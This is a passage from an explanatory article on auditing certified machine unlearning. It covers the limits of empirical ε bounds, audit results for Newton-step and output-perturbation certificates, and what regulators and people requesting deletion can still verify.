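The near-zero results for certified methods are less informative than they look. The auditors tested these methods with six batches of 750 images, because the noise hid any signal from smaller batches. By their formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have shown an ε of only about 3.2. The audit therefore couldn't have confirmed or refuted even the weakest certificate they tried, at ε = 100,000. Rewind-to-delete also had very low bounds, but its network was only about 4% accurate before unlearning, so there was little to unlearn. Two of the three auditors also helped develop the noisy fine-tuning method.

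The test also assumes δ = 0, but the certified methods allow a positive δ. With thousands of batches, there are so many possible sets of guesses that even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ would make the bound useless. A high result is strong evidence of poor forgetting, but strictly it refutes only a claim with δ = 0.

On small convex problems, the auditors can make a sharper comparison by testing a real deletion directly against an empty request and keeping the certificate's own δ. They tested Sekhari and colleagues' Newton step on a one-parameter cubic loss, and they tested output perturbation on linear regression. They chose data that made the deletion as easy to detect as possible.

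| Certified ε | Audited bound, Newton step | Audited bound, output perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10.2, the most the test could show |

The passive certificate is closer than the active one to what the audit can detect. On the cubic loss, the largest Newton residual found was 22% of the proven bound. On logistic regression it was 0.003%, and the audit found nothing. The worst-case noise added after the Newton step therefore seems far larger than necessary, at least against someone who sees only the new model.

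### What still rests on trust

An audit of this kind requires the code, the data and many training runs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' experiments took about two weeks of computing. A developer or a regulator with full access could do this for a small model, but an outsider with one released model could not. An audit can only refute a certificate, because failing to find a leak doesn't prove that there is none. That assurance has to come from the proof.

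For a convex model with deterministic training, a regulator holding the retained data could compute the retrained model w_R and check that the released model is about σ√d away from it. If the required noise is large compared with the original model's distance from w_R, this check would catch a developer who added no noise or did nothing at all. But the regulator sees only one random draw, so it couldn't tell whether the developer drew the noise once, as the proof assumes, or drew it many times and released the most accurate result.

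People who request deletion can check even less. Some researchers have proposed that people plant a hidden trigger in their own data and test whether the model still reacts to it after the deletion, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest developer can cheat such tests. With passive noise added at training time, the model is the same before and after the deletion, so its behaviour can't show whether the developer received the request. With either passive or active unlearning, the person also has to trust that the developer erased the record from storage, used valid constants in the noise formula and kept no noise-free copy of the old model.
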